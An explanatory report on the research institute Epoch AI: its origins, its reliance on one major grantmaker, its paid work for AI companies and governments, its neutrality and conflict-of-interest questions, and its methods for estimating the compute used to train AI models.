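# Epoch AI: its founding, its funding and its measurement of AI trends

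## What Epoch AI is and how it began

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects and publishes data on artificial intelligence. Its databases cover the computation used for AI models, the chips and data centers that supply it, the models' test scores, and AI companies' spending. It is headquartered in San Francisco and, according to its *For press* page, takes no position on policy. Seven people founded it in April 2022 out of a volunteer project that began in 2021.

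A current AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train the model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters until the output improves. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about three years to perform 10^23 FLOP, and a thousand of those chips working together with no loss of efficiency would take a little over a day.

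Forecasters care about training compute because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the paper that made the group well known, argues that compute affects all the other factors that influence how fast AI improves, has grown surprisingly regularly, and can be measured. It can therefore serve as a proxy for progress, though an imperfect one, since two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

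In 2021, people outside the large AI companies had few sources for these numbers. Jaime Sevilla, later the institute's director, wrote in *Parameter count of ML systems through time* that when he started looking, he knew of only one OpenAI post, "AI and compute", and some small tables in research papers. He later argued in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that, by default, a few people who work closely with the technology hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and late view. That only partly explains the gap in the early years, because many of the facts were already in print, in hundreds of separate academic papers, but nobody had read them all and done the calculations.

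### From a spreadsheet to an institute

Sevilla, a Spaniard with degrees in mathematics and computer engineering, began a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, and pandemic restrictions kept him indoors. "Surprisingly, there was no one doing systematic analysis" of trends in machine learning, he told Henshall (2024) for the Time profile *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. His first collaborator was Pablo Villalobos, who as a schoolboy had heard Sevilla give a talk on AI at the high school they both attended. The two spent their spare time going through papers and recording the details each one gave about its model.

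They began with parameter counts. Sevilla wrote in the early post that training compute and dataset size were more interesting, but that parameters were particularly easy to estimate. A paper that describes a model's architecture usually contains enough information to calculate the number. One reader of *Parameter count of ML systems through time* pointed out that some models are sparse, which means that they use only a small fraction of their parameters on a given input. A sparse model with more than a trillion parameters may therefore perform far less arithmetic per input than its size suggests, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses nearly all of its 175 billion every time. The reader suggested plotting FLOP (floating-point operations), which would make the two kinds of model comparable. The group's best-known paper did measure compute.

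Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* presents the first dataset, which had 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. Its compilers knew of no larger public one. Sevilla (2021) announced the dataset on July 1, 2021, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He also used the post to recruit people to help. He said they would come to weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter information from them in a spreadsheet, and he recommended the work as a good first project for people interested in machine learning.

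Sevilla paused his PhD to work on this. The resulting paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, came out in February 2022. It lists the compute used to train 123 milestone systems and divides the field's history into three periods of compute growth. The 123 systems, which span some seventy years, are a selection, and someone had to decide what counted as a milestone, so Henshall's statement that the volunteers had documented the inputs of every significant AI model ever created is too strong. The paper spread quickly online. When Epoch AI announced its founding, it listed Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD among those who had already featured the work.

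After that reception, Sevilla sought money from philanthropic donors. In April 2022 the group met for a retreat, decided to become an organization and picked the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. They announced it publicly in June, with seven founders. Sevilla was director. Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director, had led strategy at the forecasting platform Metaculus and worked at the Future Tech Lab at MIT. Lennart Heim studied what the findings meant for policy. Marius Hobbhahn built models of when advanced AI might arrive, Villalobos and Anson Ho did research, and Edu Roldán wrote the software. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, July 2022) shows that four of the seven still had second affiliations: Sevilla at Aberdeen, Besiroglu at MIT, Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Hobbhahn at the University of Tübingen.

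The founders said they wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to study trends in machine learning and use the numbers to make quantitative forecasts. Ho had already written guides to two forecasting models, one of them by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They intended the work for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers making decisions about AI strategy. By June 2025 Sevilla was describing a broader mission of improving society's understanding of where AI is going, for anybody who needs it.

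Epoch AI's first research questions came from a community that expected AI to become very powerful and worried about the consequences. This helps explain why the institute started with the inputs to the largest models and only later turned to topics such as everyday AI use, though it has no bearing on whether a given compute estimate is right.

### Funder, sponsor and legal status

Epoch AI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate organization in June 2017, as GiveWell (2017) recounts. In June 2022 it recommended a $1.96 million grant to the new institute. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the grant under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. Because the grant was for general support and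 not for a specific project, Epoch could decide how to spend it.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The new name was meant to reflect its work as a funder and adviser to many donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). A 2023 grant from Open Philanthropy and a 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving therefore come from the same grantmaker, which is by far the largest donor listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*.

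Besides receiving funding from Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI worked closely with it, the founders wrote in 2022. One of their two advisers, Tom Davidson, was on Open Philanthropy's staff, and the other was the MIT researcher Neil Thompson. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy work, said in a testimonial for Epoch AI's 2025 impact report that the funder's grantmaking strategy depends on when advanced AI will arrive, and that Epoch AI's reports had been a frequent source of numbers for that analysis.

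For nearly three years, Epoch AI was legally part of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes a project under its own legal and tax status. Donors give to the sponsor, which holds the money for the project and commonly handles payroll, contracts and accounts. A new group can then start hiring without first setting up its own charity, but it has no separate legal existence or board, and its finances are part of the sponsor's. Rethink Priorities' AI governance team also collaborated with Epoch AI on research, which a fiscal sponsor doesn't have to do. Epoch AI called the sponsor's Special Projects team a core part of its success in its *2022 impact report*.

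Epoch AI left this arrangement in early 2025, when it became an independent 501(c)(3) organization, according to its impact report for that year (Epoch AI, 2026). Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities from income tax, and American donors can generally deduct gifts to such organizations.

The corporation existed before the institute became independent. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024), dated December 2, 2024, lists Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc. as a Delaware corporation with Besiroglu as chief executive, Davidson as vice president, Sevilla as treasurer and María de la Lama as secretary and chief financial officer. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a profile on a website that republishes charity filings, includes the corporation's first tax return, for 2024. The return shows revenue of only $180,010 and four unpaid officers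 who each worked between one and four hours a week for the corporation. The institute reported raising $7 million that year, almost forty times the revenue on the return. The most likely explanation is that nearly all its business still ran through Rethink Priorities while the new corporation was getting started.

Epoch AI gained a board of directors when it became independent. In January 2026 the members were Sevilla, de la Lama, Davidson and Cotra. Sevilla, the executive director, and de la Lama, the head of operations, manage the institute from day to day. The other two already had ties to it, since Davidson had advised it from the beginning and Cotra had built one of the forecasting models that Ho explained in 2022. Small nonprofits often have boards like this, but they provide less outside oversight than the word "independent" might suggest.

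### Staff and range of work

At the end of 2022 Epoch AI had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time employees. It stayed about that size until at least June 2024, when Henshall counted 13 employees. In its *2024 Impact Report*, Epoch AI reported ten new hires that year and a 77 percent increase in staff, which is consistent with a starting staff of 13. It hoped to reach 27 full-time employees by the end of 2025 if fundraising went well.

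Epoch AI finished 2025 with 21 people. Part of the shortfall came from the departure of Besiroglu and three other employees, who had left by June to start a company called Mechanize. In early 2026, Epoch AI's staff page listed 22 people, including three of its founders (Sevilla, Ho and Roldán). The number has probably risen since, as six people credited on the institute's publications from October and November 2026 are not on that page, though some of them may be contractors or guests.

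The range of Epoch AI's work has grown much more than its staff. In 2022 the main product was one dataset of models with an interactive chart. By the end of 2024 there were separate collections for notable models, large-scale models above 10^23 FLOP, AI chips, and benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Epoch AI had also begun to write its own benchmarks, starting with FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. According to the 2024 report, the staff added more than 1,200 models to the database that year but only some 170 estimates of training compute, or about one for every seven models. A model can therefore be in the database without an estimate of how much computation was used to train it.

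In 2025 the institute began tracking the industry's physical infrastructure, with one database of GPU clusters, the large groups of chips on which companies train and run models, and another of the biggest data centers. Researchers use satellite images and permit records to follow the data centers' construction, power use and computing capacity. Unlike the academic papers of 2021, this evidence does not depend on developers choosing to publish. In October 2025 the institute released the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on at least four benchmarks, out of more than three dozen, into a single number. It added data on chip sales in January 2026.

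Epoch AI has most recently added AI companies and users to the subjects it studies. Its *Our latest work* for November 2026 lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and a trial of six AI models on the institute's own work tasks, in which none reached the standard it expects of an employee. A study from late October found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using a large language model. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* also mentions polls and interviews on how academics, AI researchers and the general public use AI and what they think of it. At the start of 2026 the institute was considering a larger polling program, building on earlier work with Blue Rose.

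Few organizations try to do all of this. Sevilla names three that come close: Our World in Data, which curates statistics on many subjects; the AI Index, which compiles AI data once a year; and Artificial Analysis, which tests models. He thinks none is quite the right comparison. Heim told Henshall in 2024 that no other database was as exhaustive and rigorous as Epoch's. Heim is a founder and was still affiliated with the institute at the time, so he was not neutral, but his claim that the database was the most exhaustive is easy to believe because so little else existed.

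The institute has also decided to be less exhaustive. In 2026 it plans to prioritize the "very frontier" of AI and track everything behind it less closely. Its data on the leading companies should be fresher as a result, but its coverage of smaller developers and more specialized models is likely to get thinner.

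## Who pays for Epoch AI and on what terms

Almost all the donations to Epoch AI come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's website lists every gift of $70,000 or more, with the date and, in all but one case, the amount. Nine of the entries are grants from Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | AI "worldview investigations" |
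| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

Open Philanthropy's own record is the source for the purpose of the February 2023 grant. The funder uses "worldview investigations" to mean research into the big uncertain questions behind its strategy, such as when advanced AI will arrive.

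The October 2026 grant makes up nearly half of the total. It is more than four times the $5 million Epoch AI spent in 2025, though Epoch AI does not state how many years the grant covers.

About 92 percent of the money is general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it likes. Open Philanthropy still decides whether to give again, and an organization with one large funder has to care about that decision. The funder has also been willing to cover the entire budget. In its 2022 impact report, Epoch said it was trying to raise $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023, and in April 2023 Open Philanthropy alone gave $6.92 million.

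### How large the funder's share is

The other donors are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also finances, gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026. Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to start an investment fund, gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Sentinel Bio paid $165,000 in two parts for work on tracking biological AI models, and the researchers Carl Shulman and Girish Sastry gave $100,000 each. These gifts come to $2,211,000, so the grantmaker's share of listed gifts is

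47,845,707 ÷ (47,845,707 + 2,211,000) = 0.956,

or about 96 percent.

That calculation leaves out gifts under $70,000, a December 2025 contribution from Schmidt Sciences that has no stated amount, and all payments from clients. Epoch AI's own estimate of its dependence on Open Philanthropy was a good deal lower, according to a commenter on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. The commenter, Meeri, quotes an appeal Epoch AI posted there as saying "Roughly 75% of our funding comes from Open Philanthropy", with the rest from other donors and service agreements. Epoch AI's Manifund account page shows five donations totaling $5,975, which did little to change those proportions.

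The two percentages can both be right because they have different denominators. Epoch AI's yearly fundraising totals are a better basis for checking them because they include payments from clients. The institute raised about $7 million in 2024, and the April grant was 59 percent of that. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators, 83 percent of it from two Open Philanthropy grants. Together, the three grants made up 73 percent of the money raised over the two years, so the figure in the appeal was reasonable.

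The 75 percent figure for Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's funding is probably out of date. Coefficient Giving gave $26.1 million in 2026, while other listed gifts totaled $646,000. Clients and small donors would have had to provide about $8 million that year to keep its share at 75 percent, more than Epoch AI raised from all sources in 2024.

However, the yearly totals don't quite match the list of gifts. Listed gifts dated 2025 add up to $9,955,000. If the institute raised $10.3 million, only about $345,000 remains for Schmidt Sciences, all the small donors and 13 commissioned projects, or at most $27,000 per project. That is very little for an organization that aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Most likely, some money counts toward a different year from the one on the list. For instance, Epoch AI may have included the $1.2 million in gifts from January 2025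 in its 2024 total.

Epoch AI is too new for its tax returns to help much in settling these questions. Most US charities file a yearly Form 990, or a shorter version of it, which shows their total revenue, though the public copy usually omits donors' names. Most of Epoch AI's income from before 2025 should appear in the returns of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, along with the income of many other projects. Epoch AI's own return for 2024, which Siviq reproduces, reports $80,010 in gifts and $100,000 in payments for services, but it doesn't cover the rest of the money raised that year. The return for 2025 should be the first to cover most of a year's income.

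Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025 as the award date of the $4,132,488 grant, ten months later than Epoch AI does, and describes it as support for two years. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The two records therefore describe the same money, and adding them together would count it twice.

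Epoch AI's date for when it received the money is more likely to be right. Adding $4.13 million to the gifts listed for 2025 would give $14.1 million, far more than the institute reported raising that year. It would also be strange for a funder to award a two-year general support grant in February and another, twice the size, in April. The foundation may have entered the grant late. The discrepancy affects the yearly shares but not the total.

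### Paid work for companies and governments

Clients also pay Epoch AI to collect data, build benchmarks, test models, write reports and give advice. It names them on the same page as its donors, although it may leave out engagements under $30,000 and doesn't publish prices.

Several of Epoch AI's clients are companies whose products it measures. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. In 2026, it also paid for an audit of the benchmark's data and for software to verify solutions to open mathematical problems. xAI commissioned an evaluation of its Grok 4 model's mathematical abilities. Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024.

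Google DeepMind has paid for a wider range of work, some of which affects how Epoch AI describes the whole industry. The company commissioned *AI in 2030*, which extrapolates trends in computing, power and data to the end of the decade and finds that the obstacles to further growth can probably be overcome. That conclusion suits a company spending heavily on growth. It might still be correct, and other people can check it because the report relies on public trends and stated assumptions.

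Google DeepMind also commissioned the "Rosetta Stone" paper, which developed a way to compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI then used this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares Google's models with those of other companies. Epoch AI launched the index independently, and applying the same formula to every model gives Google no obvious advantage. Still, anyone using the index to compare Google with OpenAI should know that both companies are clients and that Google helped pay for the underlying research.

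Other clients want to know how AI will affect their business. Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, has paid for consultations through its AIA Labs. Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment firm, commissioned research on the scaling of reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful outputs. The energy research nonprofit EPRI paid for a report on how much electricity AI training needs. Public-sector clients include the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the British research funder ARIA, and the EU AI Office, which supervises the providers of the largest models under the EU's AI Act.

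Epoch AI doesn't publish all of this work. In the institute's June 2025 account of its mission, Sevilla explained that ARIA and Sentinel Bio each received a brief private report on their strategic questions, while the institute published the data it had collected in the process. Some government consultations on sensitive topics stay entirely private. Sevilla also wrote that the institute was considering testing models for AI companies before release, but worried that nondisclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

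Before accepting a partner, Epoch AI asks itself six questions:

- Will the partner make important decisions that affect the course of AI? It particularly likes to work with governments.
- Will the project improve its own understanding of AI?
- Can it release the work publicly?
- Will it have full editorial independence over publishable outputs?
- Can it learn from the partner?
- Is the price at least what an industry consultant would charge? A lower price would mean that donors were subsidizing the client.

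It puts any profit back into its mission, mainly into public research.

The question about editorial independence seems to be a late addition, since Sevilla's list of June 2025 has the other five questions but not that one. He promised in the same piece that the institute would always report what the data showed, so the principle is older than the question. Making editorial independence a criterion for choosing partners is an improvement, but the institute still puts these questions to itself, and outsiders can't check the answers. The wording also leaves room for influence, because a client can affect which subject the institute studies, and some private reports never become "publishable outputs".

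Meeri complained that the Manifund appeal didn't mention industry funding and doubted that the institute was being transparent. The complaint about the appeal is fair, because "service agreements with collaborators" vaguely described contracts that included one with OpenAI. Epoch AI has since become more open. An earlier version of its funding page, *Our Funding*, already named OpenAI and Google DeepMind but listed only gifts above $100,000. The current page has a lower threshold and a much longer list of clients.

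Epoch AI does not publish how much AI companies pay it, so nobody outside the organization can calculate what share of its revenue comes from their contracts. Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes comparable figures. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6 percent from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Those shares are not small, but readers can take them into account.

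### Neutrality, lobbying and AI stocks

Epoch AI says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it reported no lobbying on its 2024 tax return. Its staff did brief members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the British government's AI directorate in 2025.

Epoch AI allows itself to describe a policy's effects. Its own example is a law that applies to models above some amount of training compute. The institute might estimate how many developers the law would cover in future years, and add that lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small. Someone who wanted the law to cover more developers could use the same estimate to argue for leaving the threshold alone, so this isn't strictly a recommendation. But lawmakers have limited attention, so Epoch AI has some influence over what they discuss when it chooses which consequences to calculate.

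Epoch AI is also neutral about AI progress itself. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and it takes on projects that could speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is public understanding. It acknowledges that FrontierMath and its scaling research may help developers, so its work can have effects that one side dislikes even though its aims are neutral. Its tax return is a little less neutral than its website, since the mission stated there includes supporting "the safe and beneficial deployment" of advanced AI.

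Epoch AI holds part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, within what it calls a diversified portfolio. The reasoning is that if AI grows very quickly, the shares will rise and Epoch AI will have more to spend when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity with its mission, but it is also a conflict of interest. The funding page used to disclose it under that heading but now does so in the frequently asked questions.

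The conflict arises because Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip sales, data center construction and AI companies' spending, and investors are among its readers and clients. A report of strong demand could raise the value of shares the institute owns. The incentive to report strong demand is weak if the holdings are small and broad. Epoch AI's disclosure doesn't include the size of the holdings, the names of the companies or any rule against trading shortly before a publication, so outsiders can't judge how strong the incentive is. Transluce has a stricter policy. It holds no equity in AI developers or other assets tied directly to their value, though it doesn't count diversified funds as direct equity.

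### Whether the funding slants the findings

The case for distrusting Epoch AI is that most of its money comes from one grantmaker, which has strong views about AI and a financial connection to an AI company. People tend not to upset whoever pays them, so Epoch AI's output may lean toward what the grantmaker wants to hear.

The first premise is true on any of the calculations above, and the second has good support. Epoch AI's early grants came from a program on AI risk, which a funder would set up only if it thought the risks could be serious. Good Ventures, the related foundation, reportedly holds a stake in Anthropic, whose models Epoch AI ranks and whose spending it estimates.

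That connection may get stronger. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor calls the grantmaker "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the main channels for donations from people who become rich when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks whether putting a charity between wealthy AI investors and the evaluators removes the investors' influence. Stan uses Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as an example, and Bak-Coleman criticizes a forum of evaluation organizations. Neither is writing about Epoch AI, but the worry about AI investors' money reaching the people who measure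 AI through a charity applies to it too.

If funding did bias Epoch AI's work, it would most likely make AI progress look faster than it is. A grantmaker that worries about powerful AI has more reason to act if powerful AI is close. Owners of AI shares, including the institute itself, also benefit when people expect rapid growth. Epoch AI's steepest trends and most confident extrapolations therefore warrant more caution than its reports of slow progress.

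It is harder to conclude from these incentives that the work is actually slanted, partly because the funder uses Epoch AI's numbers to plan its own grants. Exaggerating to please the funder would undermine those plans. This is a good reason to doubt that Epoch AI exaggerates deliberately, but a weaker reason to doubt that shared assumptions bias its work. Two of Epoch AI's four directors as of January 2026, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, have worked for Open Philanthropy, and people from the same intellectual circle can make the same mistake without anyone applying pressure.

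Publishing the data is a better safeguard, because it lets people who don't share those assumptions look for mistakes. On the Manifund page for *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a donor recalls thinking that Epoch AI was wrong to count a sparse model's total parameters instead of only the active ones. Epoch AI later published a newsletter defending its choice, and the donor found it convincing. This shows that an outsider could see enough of the method to object to a specific step, although the donor was an admirer who gave a token amount rather than a hostile auditor.

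Epoch AI's findings are also mixed. It has reported a possible acceleration in AI capabilities from around April 2024, and its economic model shows how AI could cause explosive growth. But all six AI models it tested on its own work tasks fell short. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says "all camps" in Washington's policy circles trust Epoch AI. Epoch AI collected that testimonial in its own survey and chose to print it, so it carries less weight than the mixed findings.

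In 2022 a reader of *Announcing Epoch*, the founders' launch post, worried that analyses like theirs could encourage people to build larger models, and asked how they decided what to publish. Someone answering for Epoch recalled at least three cases in which it had dropped a project or removed information from an article because "we may not want to call attention about this topic". The same person thought that talking about scaling was unlikely to make big companies invest much more, and that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such topics. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Open Philanthropy had asked for the omissions, but they came from a concern about speeding up AI that was common among the people who funded and advised the institute. Open data would not reveal this kind of influence on which studies Epoch drops or what it removes from its articles.

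More donors would reduce Epoch AI's dependence on Coefficient Giving, but few are of comparable size. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* ranks funders in the field roughly by the money they move each year, and Coefficient Giving is far ahead of the next one, Longview Philanthropy. Epoch AI could also reduce this dependence by selling more work to AI companies and investors. Some supporters instead hoped that donations would make it less reliant on commercial partners. Meeri was skeptical, since Sevilla had said that the institute planned to keep working with OpenAI. For readers comparing AI companies' models, more reliance on commercial income would probably be worse than the current dependence on Coefficient Giving. A company that pays for an evaluation of its own model has an obvious interest in which model comes first, while a philanthropic funder that gives general support has only an indirect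 one.

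## Estimating the computation used to train a model

A reader who distrusts Epoch AI's funders can redo much of its arithmetic, because it publishes its methods and, for 45 percent of the models in its database, notes explaining particular figures. The arithmetic is easy when a developer describes how it trained a model, and most of the uncertainty is in the estimates for models without such a description.

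### Which models are in the database

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets only three requirements for a model to enter the database: reliable documentation must show that it exists, it must learn from data, and someone must have trained it. The database therefore includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine from the early 1950s, but excludes a theoretical work on similar machines because it has no trained model.

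The bar for a notable model is higher. A model qualifies if it meets any of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a task of real interest, usually on a recognized benchmark
- comparable historical importance
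- a judgment by Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as the others

Some of this is discretionary, and Epoch AI's pages aren't fully consistent on the rest. *AI models*, Epoch AI's page for exploring the data, gives the citation threshold as 1,000. It also defines a "frontier model" as one in the top ten by training compute at its release, while *Records*, the guide to the database fields, uses the top five. Anyone filtering the data by these labels needs to know which definition applies.

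Epoch AI finds models through an automated weekly web search, news coverage, literature reviews and suggestions. It aims to add major releases within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that used the most compute, so the database leans toward large models by design.

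Each entry has fields for the model's developer, date, parameters, training data, hardware and more, but many of them are empty. Of the 3,731 models that Epoch AI counts in its field guide, 2,377 have a parameter count and 1,429 have a figure for training compute.

Epoch AI also labels its confidence in each entry. Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines the labels as 90 percent confidence intervals, meaning that the true value should fall inside the range about nine times in ten. The ranges are wide:

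| Label | Possible error in either direction | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | about 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

The top of the "Speculative" range is almost a thousand times the bottom. A single label covers parameters, training data and compute, and it reflects the least certain of the three, usually compute. Epoch AI adopted the 90 percent definition in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The data explorer still describes "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of three, which slightly overstates their accuracy because about one in ten should fall outside that range.

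### Counting the operations

Epoch AI prefers to calculate how much arithmetic the training required. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. This stage, called the forward pass, takes two operations per parameter.

The model then compares its prediction with the real text, and the computer works backward through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At each layer, the computer must calculate how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs so that it can continue to the layer before. That makes four more operations per parameter, for a total of six:

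training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data more than once, each repetition counts again. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, the calculation is

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

The short formula works for dense language models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and multiplies by three to include the backward pass. Its worked example is the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models have since adopted. A forward pass takes 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token. Multiplying that by three, and then by the 7.5 billion tokens used in training (counting repetitions), gives a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

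For the same model, with 213 million parameters, the short formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, over a third more than the layer-by-layer total. The difference seems to come from a mistake in Epoch AI's example, which gives each of the model's attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) 64 numbers per token as input, instead of the 1,024 in the original design. Correcting this raises the layer-by-layer total to about 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP, close to the short formula's result. The mistake is small compared with the threefold error that even the "Confident" label allows, and it could be found only because Epoch AI published every step.

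### Counting the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer says the chip can perform. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI estimates that utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent for large training runs.

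OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. OpenAI didn't give the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers and a utilization of 0.3:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

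Those assumptions are why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. Its earlier guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, sets out both methods. In a summary of the guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues wrote that they weren't sure what utilization was best to assume, but recommended 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other models. Measurements are still rare, as only 63 models in the database have a figure for the preferred measure of utilization. The range is narrow, though, and assuming 40 percent when the true figure is 30 makes an estimate only a third too high.

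The number format can matter more. Many chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the gap between older formats can be bigger. A developer trained the medical language model MedBERT on one V100 for a week but didn't report the number format or whether the training used the chip's fastest circuits. Those details could change the estimate by a factor of four, so Epoch AI uses MedBERT as an example of a "Likely" estimate. Epoch AI also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so two runs with the same training compute may have needed quite different amounts of hardware.

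When a developer discloses enough, the two methods can check each other. Meta released Llama 2-70B in 2023 with 70 billion parameters and reported that it had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Meta also reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, whose peak speed is about 312 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilization of 40 percent, this gives

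1,720,320 × 3,600 × 311.84 trillion × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two results differ by 9 percent. They would match at a utilization of 43.5 percent, which is well within the normal range, so the assumed 40 percent was probably a little low.

Epoch AI seems to have recorded 8.1 × 10^23, about halfway between the two figures (the field guide prints "8.1e+0", apparently missing the end of the exponent). The guide also lists a utilization of 0.4191975017 for the model, which is exactly 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. Epoch AI must have calculated the utilization from the compute estimate rather than measured it, so it isn't independent evidence for that estimate.

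### When the developer discloses neither

Both methods are reliable for a model like Llama 2, but the leading companies now publish little about their best models. According to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, for example, Anthropic hasn't disclosed the parameter count, architecture or training data of Claude Opus 5. Estimates for such models have to rely on other evidence.

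Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark, since scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off near the maximum. It then uses the curve to infer compute from a score. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP typically score 70 percent on a test, Epoch AI estimates about 10^25 FLOP for a model with unknown training compute that scores 70 percent. It combines many benchmarks, checks whether the results stay similar when it leaves some scores out, and also considers what it knows about the developer's chips.

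This method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones. If its developer can get the same score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of leading language models from 2024, it tried to reduce this error by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But it can fit the curves only to models whose compute is known, and a company that doesn't disclose its compute may well have a more efficient model.

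Estimating compute from test scores also makes some later uses of the data circular, because these estimates can't help show that more compute leads to higher scores. Epoch AI says to exclude them from such studies and records the estimation method in a separate field so that people can filter them out.

Other estimates rely on leaks and secondhand reports. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used such reports to roughly estimate the hardware and the length of the training run, and it labels the resulting figure "Speculative".

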